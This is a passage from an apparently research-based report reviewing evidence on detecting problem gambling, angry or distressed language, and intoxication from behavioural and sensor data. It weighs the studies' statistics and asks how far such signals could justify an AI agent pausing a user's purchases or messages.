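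Auer and Griffiths obtained the records of 1,287 customers of a European online casino who had answered the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). Sixty of them had chosen "almost always" for every question, but only eight had scored one point below the maximum. The researchers suspected that some people had clicked through without reading, so they removed everyone who had answered implausibly fast. Of the 945 who remained, 248 (26%) were probable problem gamblers.

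The researchers then summarised each player's previous 30 days in features such as the average loss per session, and trained two kinds of model on 80% of the players to predict who had scored 8 or more. When tested on the other 20%, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.729. Gradient boosting, which also combines many simpler models, reached 0.67.

Auer and Griffiths are generous in calling this high accuracy. The test set contained only about 190 people, of whom roughly 50 would have been problem gamblers, so the AUC could easily be off by 0.08 in either direction, and the gap between the two methods may be due to chance. Players also chose to take the questionnaire, which was in the "Responsible Gaming" section of the site. People who look for such a page probably worry about their gambling more than most customers, and the model might perform differently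 on customers who never visit it. Auer works for neccton, which supplies player-tracking software to gambling operators, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

Other studies have reported similar or lower figures. Auer and Griffiths cite an AUC of 0.73 from a study of online poker players and a range of 0.58 to 0.657 from Louderback and colleagues, who used a different questionnaire and records from 2005 to 2010. The better results are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but any cut-off still misclassifies many players.

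In a second analysis in the same paper, Auer and Griffiths sorted the 945 players into five groups by their behaviour, without using their questionnaire scores. One group of 287 players contained 124 problem gamblers. An operator that intervened with everyone in this group would reach half of the problem gamblers in the sample, but 57% of the people it contacted would not be problem gamblers. That percentage would be higher among ordinary customers, because fewer of them have a problem.

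Surprisingly, problem gamblers bet less than the others over the 30 days, an average of €3,253 compared with €7,032, and played on fewer days. This is probably because 46% of them had taken a break from the site during the month, compared with 12% of the others. An alert based on monthly turnover would therefore have flagged mostly people who were not problem gamblers. When problem gamblers did play, they lost an average of €68 per gambling day, while the others came out about €4 ahead.

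Larger samples also show that markers of harm correlate with questionnaire answers. FDJ United (2024), a gambling operator, matched 21,464 customers' PGSI scores to their account records and found more markers, such as declined deposits, among those who scored 8 or higher. But even a reliable difference between group averages can be of little use in assessing one customer.

### Under 1% a day and 26% of a sample

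The Senet score flags fewer than 1% of bettors on an average day, while more than a quarter of the casino players reported serious problems. Much of this gap comes from comparing a day with a longer period. The PGSI normally covers the past 12 months, and a person can have a gambling problem all year but cross the score's threshold only occasionally. If 20% of customers crossed it on ten days each in a year and nobody else did, the share above it on an average day would be 20% × 10/365, or about 0.5%.

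The studies also covered different people. McAuliffe and colleagues scored an unselected group of sports bettors, while Auer and Griffiths studied casino players who had chosen to take a self-test. Risk varies widely between gambling products. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that problem gambling affects 1.4% of adults worldwide but around 16% of people who play online casino games or slots.

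Some problems are also hard to detect from one operator's records. The operator usually can't tell whether a £300 loss is trivial to a customer or was next month's rent. About 75% of the problem gamblers in PwC's survey used more than one gambling site, so a person's six deposits in an evening may be split into two on each of three sites. An AI agent that handled all of a user's payments would have the combined record, and in this respect could do better than any single operator.

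Auer and Griffiths suggest another reason, that people report their gambling spending inaccurately. This explanation seems weak. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reports that people can underestimate their losses by more than half, which would make questionnaires identify too few problem gamblers. More plausibly, the score's thresholds are too high for some of the people it should identify, as McAuliffe and colleagues suspected.

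### Predicting self-exclusion

Because questionnaires reach few customers, many researchers instead predict self-exclusion, in which players block themselves from a site for a period they choose. Every operator has a record of who has done this. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, studied 25,720 customers of three operators in six countries. They used play in November and December 2020 to predict who would self-exclude in January 2021, and 414 people did. Customers were more likely to self-exclude if they had changed their spending limits or self-excluded before, used more payment methods, made more deposits per session or played more types of game. In five of the six countries, the amounts people bet, lost or deposited did not improve the prediction.

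Self-exclusion is rare, so it is hard to predict with a simple rule. Of the 204 players who had excluded themselves in the previous 30 days, 26 did so again in January, about eight times the rate among other players. But an operator that contacted all 204 would have reached 178 people who did not self-exclude that month and missed 388 other players who did.

Self-exclusion is also a poor substitute for problem gambling as a training label. In PwC's survey, 80% of people who considered themselves problem gamblers had never self-excluded, and only 31% of those who had self-excluded considered themselves problem gamblers. A model trained on this label predicts who is likely to use a protective tool, but the people in most danger may be those who never use it.

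Hopfgartner and colleagues trained their models on data from five countries at a time, tested them on the sixth, and concluded that the predictions carried over. Ghaharian and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing evidence that risk models transfer poorly between brands and over time. The two findings may be compatible, since Hopfgartner and colleagues' data covered only three months, too short a period to test whether a model stays accurate for years. An operator would be unwise to buy a model trained on another site's customers without testing it on its own customers.

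Such tests are hard to compare because researchers and companies use different data, definitions of risk and measures of success. Ghaharian and colleagues list commercial claims of more than 80%, 87% and more than 90% accuracy, none of them independently reviewed. Accuracy here means the share of all customers whom the model classifies correctly, so a useless model can score well. If 10% of customers have a gambling problem, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate. In Auer and Griffiths' sample, which had many problem gamblers, such a model would still be 74% accurate.

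Common definitions of risk markers would help a little. A draft European standard, *Online Gambling*, sets out how to measure markers such as the volume of stakes, speed of play, deposits and cancelled withdrawals. But agreeing on how to measure these markers doesn't settle what they should predict. The systematic review *Online Gambling Detection Systems* notes that studies of harm detection test their models against proxies rather than clinical diagnoses.

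### A lasting problem or a bad night

Auer and Griffiths' random forest uses 30 days of play to predict answers to questions about a lasting problem, so it mostly detects a trait. Age was among its most influential inputs, and it barely changes from day to day. Another was the number of breaks from play, which partly reflects a player's earlier decision to stop. PwC's score could give a first reading after a week, but strong predictions required three to six months of records. Scores of this kind can help an operator decide whom to telephone next week, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to delay a deposit that someone is trying to make now.

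A few features come closer to measuring a momentary state, especially those related to chasing losses, which means gambling more to win back lost money. In Auer and Griffiths' data, problem gamblers made an average of 1.41 deposits per session, compared with 1.04 for other players. The 79 people who reported the most serious harm averaged 1.53. Repeated deposits suggest that the player set aside one sum, lost it and then changed their mind about how much to spend, which looks much like the hot-cold empathy gap.

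*An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* compared several measures of chasing among online casino players. Frequent deposits within a session were the best indicator of high-risk gambling, while measures based on a day's total spending had no correlation with it. If that is right, an operator that looks only at daily totals will miss the pattern it should look for. However, the study took its risk ratings from an assessment tool called Mentor, not from players' own reports, according to a review by Delfabbro and colleagues. This makes the evidence partly circular, because the result may in part reflect which behaviour Mentor already treats as risky.

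Playing until the account is empty is a weaker signal. Among problem gamblers, 78% of sessions ended with less than €5 left in the account, but so did 65% of other players' sessions. Many people deposit what they are willing to lose and stop when it is gone. The signal also comes after the money has been lost. It is probably more informative when another deposit follows within minutes, and the operator can still hold back that new money.

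Software can check for signs that a person is chasing losses while they are still playing. Auer and Griffiths cite two earlier studies that defined chasing as three or more deposits within 12 hours, or a deposit less than an hour after a bet. Suppose a player deposits €50 at 10 p.m., loses it by 10:40 and deposits another €50 at 10:45. The second deposit meets the definition, so the site could ask a question or impose a delay before accepting it. But somebody who calmly adds €5 to finish a game would meet it too. A rule that required a third deposit, or required each deposit to be larger than the last, would interrupt fewer people but detect chasing later.

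More recent work measures loss chasing in more detail. Edson, Louderback and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Loss Chasing among Online Gamblers*, measured it by bet size, betting odds and the time between bets, using the records of 36,331 sports bettors and 34,596 daily fantasy sports players. All three can change within a single session. Edson, Tom and LaPlante (2026), in *Investigating the impact of loss accumulation periods*, tested which losses are most useful for recognising chasing, comparing the most recent loss with total losses over the day, the week, the month and the whole record. Both studies judged their measures by how well they predicted potential gambling harm, so they still tested whether chasing identifies people at risk rather than when to interrupt them.

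None of these models was trained on players' reports of how they felt when they made a particular deposit, so a feature that distinguishes problem gamblers from other people may not distinguish a problem gambler's bad nights from ordinary ones. To test this, researchers would have to compare each player's sessions with one another, perhaps by asking players during some sessions whether they had meant to deposit again and asking the next day whether they regretted it. PwC identified 39 "daily triggers" that operators could use to intervene almost immediately, alongside the 22 markers in its slower score. These triggers are fast enough for a pause, but that doesn't show that they detect when a player is in an unusual state.

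An operator could also slow users down without assessing their state of mind. Auer and Griffiths point out that sites try to make depositing as easy as possible, often with a single click, and they suggest making frequent deposits harder. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* raises the possibility of a maximum number of deposits per session. This would be uniform friction because the same limit would apply to everyone, but it would mainly affect people who deposit repeatedly.

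### Britain's customer interaction rule

Most companies licensed to offer online gambling in Britain must follow Social Responsibility Code Provision 3.4.3, most of which took effect in September 2022. It requires them to monitor customers from the moment an account opens, so they can't wait months to build a baseline of normal behaviour. They must use at least seven kinds of indicator: the amount a customer spends, spending patterns, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour such as chasing losses, what the customer says when contacting the company, the use of tools such as deposit limits, and account details such as failed deposits.

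The operator must then match its action to the number and strength of the indicators. The Gambling Commission's guidance gives examples ranging from pop-up messages to telephone calls, compulsory spending limits and time-outs imposed by the operator. If weaker measures fail, the operator must end its relationship with the customer. It need not take these steps in order, and a serious warning sign on a customer's first day calls for strong action that same day.

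When strong indicators appear, the operator must stop marketing to the customer, block new bonuses and take automated action quickly. The guidance suggests immediately blocking gambling or deposits while staff decide what to do next. Protection must also be as good overnight as during the day. In practice this requires automation, because the riskiest customers are more likely to play when few staff are at work.

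The code requires operators to manually review the automated process in each customer's case and let the customer contest the decision, but the guidance calls for a substantive manual review only if the customer does contest it. Operators must tell customers about significant automated decisions and their right to contest them, but a customer who is ashamed of having been blocked may prefer to open an account elsewhere rather than argue.

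The rule also covers temporary conditions. According to the guidance, a vulnerable situation can be permanent, temporary or intermittent, and may follow a bereavement or the loss of a job. In one case it describes, a customer told the operator about a recent bereavement and a struggle with gambling but continued to receive bonus offers. The operator did not need a behavioural model to identify this customer as vulnerable, because the customer had explained the situation directly.

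Operators must also check whether a customer's play changed after an intervention and test their overall approach, for example by trying different actions. Mail Goggles never had this kind of evaluation. The guidance recommends asking a sample of customers to complete a problem gambling questionnaire afterwards, which would provide some of the independent evidence that most prediction studies lack.

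The rule's main weakness is that each operator defines "strong indicators" for itself. To limit this discretion, the rule requires operators to intervene each year with a share of their customers at least equal to the published problem gambling rate for their products. This should expose operators whose thresholds are so high that they contact hardly anyone, but an operator could still meet the target by contacting the wrong people. The Commission can also punish individual failures. Ghaharian and colleagues report that it fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million in March 2025, partly because the company had failed to identify that a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days might be at risk.

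At the end of May 2026, the guidance still listed its last update as 30 August 2023. A separate measure may soon add a fixed trigger. GICNT, an unofficial website that follows gambling regulation, reports that the Commission's board decided on 7 July 2026 to introduce financial risk assessments in stages, starting on a date yet to be confirmed. In the first stage, net deposits of more than £5,000 within a rolling 24 hours would trigger an assessment, with a lower threshold of £2,500 for higher-risk groups, including customers under 25. A 24-hour total can reveal a binge much sooner than a model built on a month of play, but a customer who deposits £400 of rent money in one night would be far below either threshold.

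## Agitated and distressed language

A gambling site has to judge a player's condition from bets and deposits, but an AI agent can also use what the user writes, such as "send it now, I'm sick of the lot of them." Social media companies have responded to heated language for years, sometimes by asking users to reconsider a post before it goes out. Twitter tested this on a large scale.

### Prompts before posting

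This kind of prompt depends on a text classifier, software that sorts text into categories. When a user clicks to post, the classifier estimates how likely the draft is to be offensive. If the estimate is above a threshold chosen by the company, the platform holds the draft and asks whether the user wants to review it.

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a Twitter feature that prompted users to reconsider abusive replies before posting them. Twitter built a classifier by further training BERT, an early language model, on tweets that people had labelled. Twitter used the classifier only on English replies to other users, to look for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks. When a draft reply scored above a set threshold, a box displayed the draft and let the user post, edit or delete it. Each user saw the box at most twice a day.

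The trial ran for six weeks from 26 February 2021 and included 219,052 users. Users entered the trial when they first wrote a reply that the classifier scored above the threshold for offensive language, and Twitter then randomly assigned them either to see the prompts or never to see one. The comparison is fair because users in both groups had just written such a reply.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Of 100 edited replies the researchers examined, 37 had become less offensive, 60 were as offensive as before and three were more offensive. In those 60, users had often changed nothing of substance or had only put asterisks in a swear word. Overall, the prompt led people to cancel or soften about 17% of the replies that triggered it.

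The prompt had a smaller effect on the total number of offensive replies. Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 over the six weeks, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The effect was probably smaller because most offensive replies went out without a prompt. People in the prompted group wrote only about two eligible replies each, partly because of the daily limit. The total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompt doesn't seem to have driven people out of conversations.

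Some of the effect outlasted the prompt. In the prompted group, 8,232 people wrote five or more eligible replies, 12.9% fewer than the 9,450 in the other group. (The paper's discussion section gives this fall as 20%, which doesn't match its own counts.) But people also got used to the prompt, cancelling 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that.

Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok had introduced similar prompts by 2021, but Katsaros and colleagues knew of none that had published detailed results. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials of a related measure with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved. This is not very surprising, because a filter gives the writer no chance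 to reconsider.

*Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) tested the closest recent design to Twitter's in a laboratory experiment. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, checked each comment for intellectual humility before it appeared. If the comment was not intellectually humble, the system held it back and suggested an improvement. The writer could accept the suggestion, adapt it or post the original. The system stopped neutral comments as well as arrogant ones, so it interrupted many people who had written nothing offensive.

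Other researchers have intervened earlier or later. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), participants whom the platform had primed with social norms wrote slightly less toxic posts than a control group, although average toxicity was low in every group. Priming needs no classifier. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tests chatbots that talk to Reddit users after moderators have removed their comments, by which time any burst of anger has probably passed. Twitter's trial is still the most direct evidence on prompts shown before posting, though Twitter paid for it and employed all three researchers at the time.

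### Offensive messages and angry writers

Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state", drawing on earlier research in which Facebook users regretted things they had posted while highly emotional. But the classifier judged only the message, so any conclusion about the writer's state was a guess. An offensive reply can also come from someone who is calmly taking revenge, believes the other person deserves it, or enjoys insulting strangers. Twitter showed all of them the same prompt, which made it closer to uniform friction for offensive replies than to friction that depends on the writer's state.

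Before the trial, five people judged each of 1,929 replies that the classifier had flagged, and in 95% of cases most of the five considered the reply toxic. The classifier's precision was therefore 95% for offensive messages, which it was built to detect, but could be far lower for angry writers. The check doesn't measure sensitivity, because the annotators saw only flagged replies. The researchers had drawn 2,500 replies but lost some of them, for example because the author had since deleted the tweet. The lost replies may have included messages that people wrote in anger and regretted.

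The researchers predicted that people who saw the prompt would later delete fewer tweets, because it would stop them from posting things they would regret. But both groups deleted about 18 tweets per person. This is only weak evidence against the hot-state theory, because prompted users cancelled fewer than 0.2 replies each. Even if they would have later deleted every one of those replies, the difference would have been far smaller than the trial's margin of error of about 0.8 deletions per person.

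A comparison of occasional and frequent offenders fits the theory less well. If the prompt worked by interrupting a passing mood, it should have worked better on people who rarely wrote offensive replies than on people who often did. Yet people who triggered it once and people who triggered it at least five times both cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt. The prompt may have worked partly by reminding people how others would read the message, or by making them worry about punishment, and either could affect someone who was calm.

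Twitter's results are a better guide to how an AI agent should handle messages than to how it should handle purchases. An agent can reasonably ask "Do you want to send this?" before sending an insulting email because of what the email says, whatever the user's mood. An order for a guitar contains nothing objectionable, so the only reason to delay it would be the user's state.

### Language models that rate the user

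A developer can also give a language model a conversation and ask it to rate the user directly, for example how angry they are on a scale from 0 to 10. This is easy to set up because it requires no special training data. But language models generate their answers partly at random, so the same model may rate the same conversation differently when run again.

In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), researchers at the telecoms company Orange, measured how much such ratings vary. They divided 15 Polish call-centre conversations into 552 segments and gave the audio and carefully prepared transcripts to GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model processed everything four times with the same settings. The researchers compared the models on 213 measures, from the number of words in a turn to the speaker's emotional tone.

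They assessed each measure with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares differences between segments with differences between repeated readings of the same segment. MS_B is the mean square between segments, a measure of how much they differ from one another. MS_W is the mean square within segments, a measure of how much the readings of a single segment differ, and k is the number of readings. The reliability of a single reading is

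ICC(3,1) = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) × MS_W)

and the reliability of the average of all k readings is

ICC(3,k) = (MS_B − MS_W) / MS_B.

A value of 1 means repeated readings agree perfectly, and a value near 0 means they are mostly noise. If MS_B is 5, MS_W is 1 and there are four readings, a single reading has a reliability of 4/8, or 0.5, while the average of the four has a reliability of 4/5, or 0.8. The model is the same in both cases, but averaging removes some of the random error.

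Krzemińska and colleagues called a measure excellent if it reached 0.9. On a single reading, only 31 of the 213 measures (14.6%) did so in all three models. Averaging four readings raised that to 89. Requiring success in all three models is strict, since a company may use only one. On a single reading, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 46 excellent measures, GPT-4o audio had 88 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 126.

The models' consistency depended heavily on what they were measuring. All three were almost perfectly consistent in counting the words in a turn, a task that an ordinary program can do. They were also fairly consistent in rating how positive or negative the speaker sounded, with single-reading reliabilities between 0.88 and 0.93. But when they estimated how far the speaker's emotions had shifted, the reliabilities ranged from about −0.05 to 0.31. This is a problem for an agent that needs to detect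 whether a user is angrier than usual. A change is generally harder to measure than a level because the difference between two readings contains the errors of both, while much of the real signal cancels out.

A noisy anger rating can be useful for comparing large groups even when it is too unreliable to justify interrupting a particular user. Suppose an agent holds any email when its anger rating reaches 7, and four readings of the same email give 5, 8, 6 and 7. Whether the user can send the email then depends on which reading the agent happened to take. But when a company averages single ratings of 10,000 customers on Monday and another 10,000 on Friday, the random errors almost cancel out. If Friday's average is even slightly higher, the difference may be real, and the company could sensibly put more staff on the phones on Fridays.

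Krzemińska and colleagues argue that averaging can't help when a decision is based on a single reading, and that repeated readings are less practical in live systems. That seems too pessimistic for an agent that is about to send a resignation letter, since it could read the user's messages four times with a delay few people would notice. But averaging removes only random error. If a model mistakes a regional accent for anger every time, all four readings will agree and be wrong. The study tested only whether the ratings were repeatable. The researchers made no claim about accuracy because they think human judges don't provide a stable standard for states such as anger.

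Changing the model can also disrupt a system that worked before. Of the 31 measures that were excellent in all three models, only nine had nearly the same values in every pair of models, so a threshold of 7 on one model might correspond to 5 on another. Upgrading from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash made most groups of measures more reliable, but the average reliability of those on personal communication style fell from 0.98 to 0.85. Fifteen calls is a small sample, and newer models may be steadier than these three, which date from 2024 and 2025. A company would still have to repeat the test each time it changed models.

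### Distress detection by AI developers

The developers of the main chatbots already search conversations for signs of a user's state, as some laws now require. They mostly look for severe distress, which is rarer and more dangerous than ordinary anger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of warning sign.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
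|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones. The groups overlap because one person can show several signs. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, the shares amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

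These are estimates of how often certain language appears, and they don't show how many users are ill. They also depend heavily on the detector. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, the false alarms alone would come to about 0.1% of users, more than OpenAI's whole figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, which it compares to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false alarms to find enough real cases.

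Of the conditions in the table, mania matters most for an agent with access to money, because it can lead to the crisis spending that people described to Money and Mental Health. But OpenAI's figures combine mania with psychosis, so they don't give a separate base rate for mania. A manic user ordering a tenth pair of shoes may also never write anything that sounds manic.

OpenAI has published much more about the quality of ChatGPT's replies than about the accuracy of its detection. In its automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated GPT-5's responses met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a detector could identify a user's state correctly and still leave the developer unsure what to do next.

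A delay may be the wrong response to acute distress, and OpenAI usually does not slow users down after detecting distress. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that moved sensitive parts of a conversation to reasoning models, which spend time working through a problem before they answer. For people who had chosen GPT-5's automatic setting or a model without reasoning, OpenAI later began sending their conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead so that they would get help more quickly.

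ChatGPT's break reminders are closer to friction. OpenAI introduced them for long sessions, so the system can rely mainly on session length and doesn't have to infer an emotion. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and it named long conversations as one area where it needed to strengthen them.

In May 2026 OpenAI extended detection beyond a single chat. A request that looks harmless by itself can mean something different if the user mentioned suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specially trained model that writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. They cover suicide,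 self-harm and harm to others, so they would not include a run of reckless purchases.

In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the underlying rates, so it's hard to tell how much these improvements mean in practice. In its evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could be worse than a mistake about one message, since it may affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later conversations.

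OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published the same month, describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative in advance, as users of the Shopper Stopper could. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send a short alert without any details of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect what the user is going through.

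The contact has to accept the invitation before the feature becomes active, so it works best for people who set it up while they are well. In September 2026, Chatterjee reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup might be difficult for someone already in crisis.

*Protecting the well-being of our users* describes Anthropic's safeguards for conversations about suicide and self-harm with its chatbot Claude. According to Toolnavs, a technology website, a classifier triggers a helpline banner when a conversation suggests a possible crisis. Anthropic's help page, *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, also offers a free safety plan. Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as user reports. It says that Claude is not intended to diagnose medical conditions.

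### What misleads a text detector

Text detectors can misjudge ordinary writing, such as writing in dialect. A classifier trained on the judgements of human annotators also learns their misunderstandings. For example, friends may greet each other with words that an outsider would take as abuse. If most of the annotators are outsiders, they will label the greeting as toxic, and a test based on their labels will count the classifier as correct when it repeats their mistake. Twitter's 95% figure has this weakness. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that many readers might see nothing offensive in a tweet that several annotators had called toxic.

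A detector could also easily mistake a second-language writer's phrasing for anger. Someone who hasn't learned the softer phrases of English may write "You must refund me today" when they mean "Could you refund me today?" Twitter's trial covered only English, and the researchers warned that a classifier might perform differently in other languages. They also expected people from different cultures to react differently to the prompt, so even an accurate detector might not have the same effect everywhere.

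Exaggeration and sarcasm can lead a model to overestimate a user's distress or to miss it. A user who writes "I'll kill my brother if he forgets the tickets again" is probably not making a threat and just wants to book seats. "Wonderful, another cancelled flight" sounds cheerful if taken literally, but the user may be angry enough to book the first replacement on the screen, even an expensive one. Earlier messages can help a model tell the difference, as can tone of voice if the user is speaking.

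Agents also handle a lot of text that the user didn't write. A tenant may paste in a landlord's abusive message and ask for a polite reply. A detector that scores the whole conversation would attribute the landlord's rage to the tenant, who may be calm. The developer could tell the model to rate only the user's own words, but people often paste text without quotation marks or explanation.

Fiction raises the same difficulty, since a novelist editing a suicide scene may not be distressed at all. Toolnavs reports that Claude's helpline banner also appears for fictional scenarios. That is sensible for a banner, because the novelist can ignore it and it may help someone who is using a story to talk about themselves. The same trigger would be a poor basis for blocking a payment, where a false alarm harms the user much more.

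Some people are always blunt. A general anger detector may flag a chef who writes "Fix this. Now." to everyone every day, even when the chef isn't angry. Comparing each message with the chef's own baseline should help. An average over 100 past messages would give a fairly steady measure of the chef's usual tone, since the random errors in individual ratings would mostly cancel out. But today's message would still be a single noisy reading, and the poor reliability of emotional shifts in the Orange study suggests that the comparison could easily be wrong.

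Users may also change how they write. Twitter users put asterisks in swear words but kept the insults, and Krzemińska and colleagues cite research in which people adjusted their style because they knew a system was analysing it. Someone who learns that angry wording delays their emails can type more politely.

Many requests to an agent contain almost no emotional language. "Buy the $900 guitar I was looking at earlier" could come from a careful shopper or from someone acting on an impulse they will soon regret. Typing errors might suggest that the user has been drinking, but correct spelling and a neutral tone don't show that the user is calm. When the agent writes a message for the user, it may remove all signs of emotion. For example, a furious user can demand a resignation letter and get three courteous paragraphs. A classifier like Twitter's, which checks only the outgoing text, would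 not flag the letter, so the agent would have to check the user's instructions instead.

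## Signs of intoxication

Drunkenness is easier to verify than anger, for which the Orange researchers had no stable standard. A breath test shows within seconds roughly how much alcohol is in a person's blood, so researchers can use it to check estimates from a phone or watch. They usually express the amount as blood alcohol concentration (BAC). Most American states set the limit for drivers at 0.08%, or 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood.

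Many studies rely on weaker evidence, such as people's own reports of their drinking. *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet, Alcohol Use, and Tobacco* (Thornton, Osman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 studies of drinking, ten of which tested apps in which people recorded their own drinks. In one study, people reported more drinks during the evening than they recalled later, and the gap grew with the amount they drank. Skin sensors, which measure alcohol passing out through the skin, don't rely on memory. But their raw readings don't translate directly into BAC, so researchers also need information such as what the person drank and when.

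### Walking, recorded by a phone or watch

Police officers ask suspected drunk drivers to walk heel to toe because alcohol affects balance. Software can look for similar signs, such as swaying or irregular steps, in data from a phone's accelerometer, which measures acceleration in three directions.

*Virtual Breathalyzer* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a fitness band and a phone could detect drunkenness from the way a person walks. The participants were 30 customers at three Tel Aviv bars that offered unlimited drinks. Each walked briefly before the first drink and again at least 15 minutes after the last, wearing the band and carrying the phone in a back pocket. The devices recorded eight seconds of each walk, and a breathalyser of the kind police use showed who was drunk. The researchers calculated 228 features of each walk, such as average acceleration, and subtracted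 the first walk's values from the second's, so their classifier judged how much a person's walking had changed during the evening.

Nine of the 30 were drunk at a threshold of 240 micrograms of alcohol per litre of breath, roughly a BAC of 0.05%. The best model, with an AUC of 0.97, identified all nine and wrongly flagged one of the other 21.

Nine people are too few to establish that the method catches nearly everyone. A detector that catches only three-quarters of drunk people would still catch nine out of nine about 8% of the time. Of the five kinds of model tested, the three weakest had AUCs between 0.20 and 0.58 at the same threshold. At a higher threshold, roughly a BAC of 0.08%, only three people counted as drunk, and the two best models missed all three. The result also depended on having both devices, since the best AUC with the phone alone was 0.57 at the 240 threshold, little better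 than guessing.

*DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework* (Uche, Agu and colleagues, 2025) used much more data. At a hospital in Rhode Island, 121 people drank alcohol under a set protocol, took breath tests and walked repeatedly along a 75-foot corridor with a phone strapped to the waist. A neural network classified stretches of walking, each about five seconds long, as sober or intoxicated. On people who were not in its training data, it reached 93% accuracy, an AUC of 0.98 and 92% sensitivity.

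Its precision was 82%, so nearly one alarm in five was wrong. More than a fifth of the recordings came from intoxicated people, and precision would be lower in ordinary use because most phone users are drunk much less of the time. Uche and colleagues suggest acting only when three to five stretches in a row look intoxicated. This should prevent an alarm after a single stumble, but a limp could still cause one because it would show up in every stretch.

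The network was also less accurate for borderline cases, with a BAC between 0.06% and 0.08%, than for people at or above 0.08%. Other methods estimate BAC as a number. In the earlier work that Uche and colleagues summarise, these estimates were typically off by about 0.017 to 0.023 percentage points, so someone at 0.07% could easily come out as 0.05% or 0.09%.

Some impressive results in this field come from studies that involved no alcohol. Thornton and colleagues describe one in which 33 people wore goggles that simulate drunkenness, and a phone app identified the simulated BAC range with 89% accuracy. The researchers trained the model on 99% of the data and tested it on the remaining 1%. Goggles mostly distort vision, so the model may have learned how people walk when they can't see properly.

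Even if phones measured gait perfectly, it would help an AI agent only some of the time, because a user may be sitting down when they make a request, such as ordering a $900 guitar from the sofa. The agent could use a reading from the user's walk home half an hour earlier, but their BAC may have risen or fallen since then.

### Predicting a binge one to six hours ahead

Bae, Suffoletto and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Mobile Phone Sensors, Machine Learning, and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried to predict binge drinking before it began. They defined a binge as at least four drinks on one occasion for a woman and five for a man. They recruited 75 people aged 21 to 25 from emergency departments around Pittsburgh, all of whom had reported a binge in the past month. For 14 weeks, an app recorded the participants' location, movement, calls and phone use, and the participants reported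 their drinking by text message.

The best weekend model used 12 hours of phone data to predict drinking three hours ahead, with 95% accuracy. The best weekday model used nine hours to predict six hours ahead, with 94.3% accuracy. Both models distinguished binges from lighter drinking and from not drinking.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for a new user. The researchers split the data into 15-minute rows, trained the models on a random 80% of them and tested on the rest, so rows from the same person on the same afternoon could end up in both sets. Location was among the most influential inputs, so a model may partly have recognised a particular person's day instead of learning what usually comes before a binge. It would have been fairer to test the models only on people who were not in the training data, as Uche and colleagues did.

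The choice of comparison times may also have made the task easier. For days without drinking, Bae and colleagues picked a random time between 6 p.m. and midnight to stand in for the start of drinking. But 66 of the 122 binges started before 6 p.m., so the model could have recognized those from the hour alone, and time of day was its most influential input.

To show that the sensors improved detection, the researchers compared their models with one that used only the day of the week, which was 60.6% accurate. They should have included the hour as well. In an earlier study of 38 young adults by the same group, the hour and the day of the week were enough to detect drinking with 90% accuracy, according to Thornton and colleagues. Mail Goggles also relied only on the time and the day.

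A reliable forecast would have an advantage over detection because the user would still be sober when it arrived. An agent could ask at 4 p.m., for example, whether to hold any large purchases until morning. But Bae and colleagues point out that a mistaken warning might make someone think of drinking when they had no plans to.

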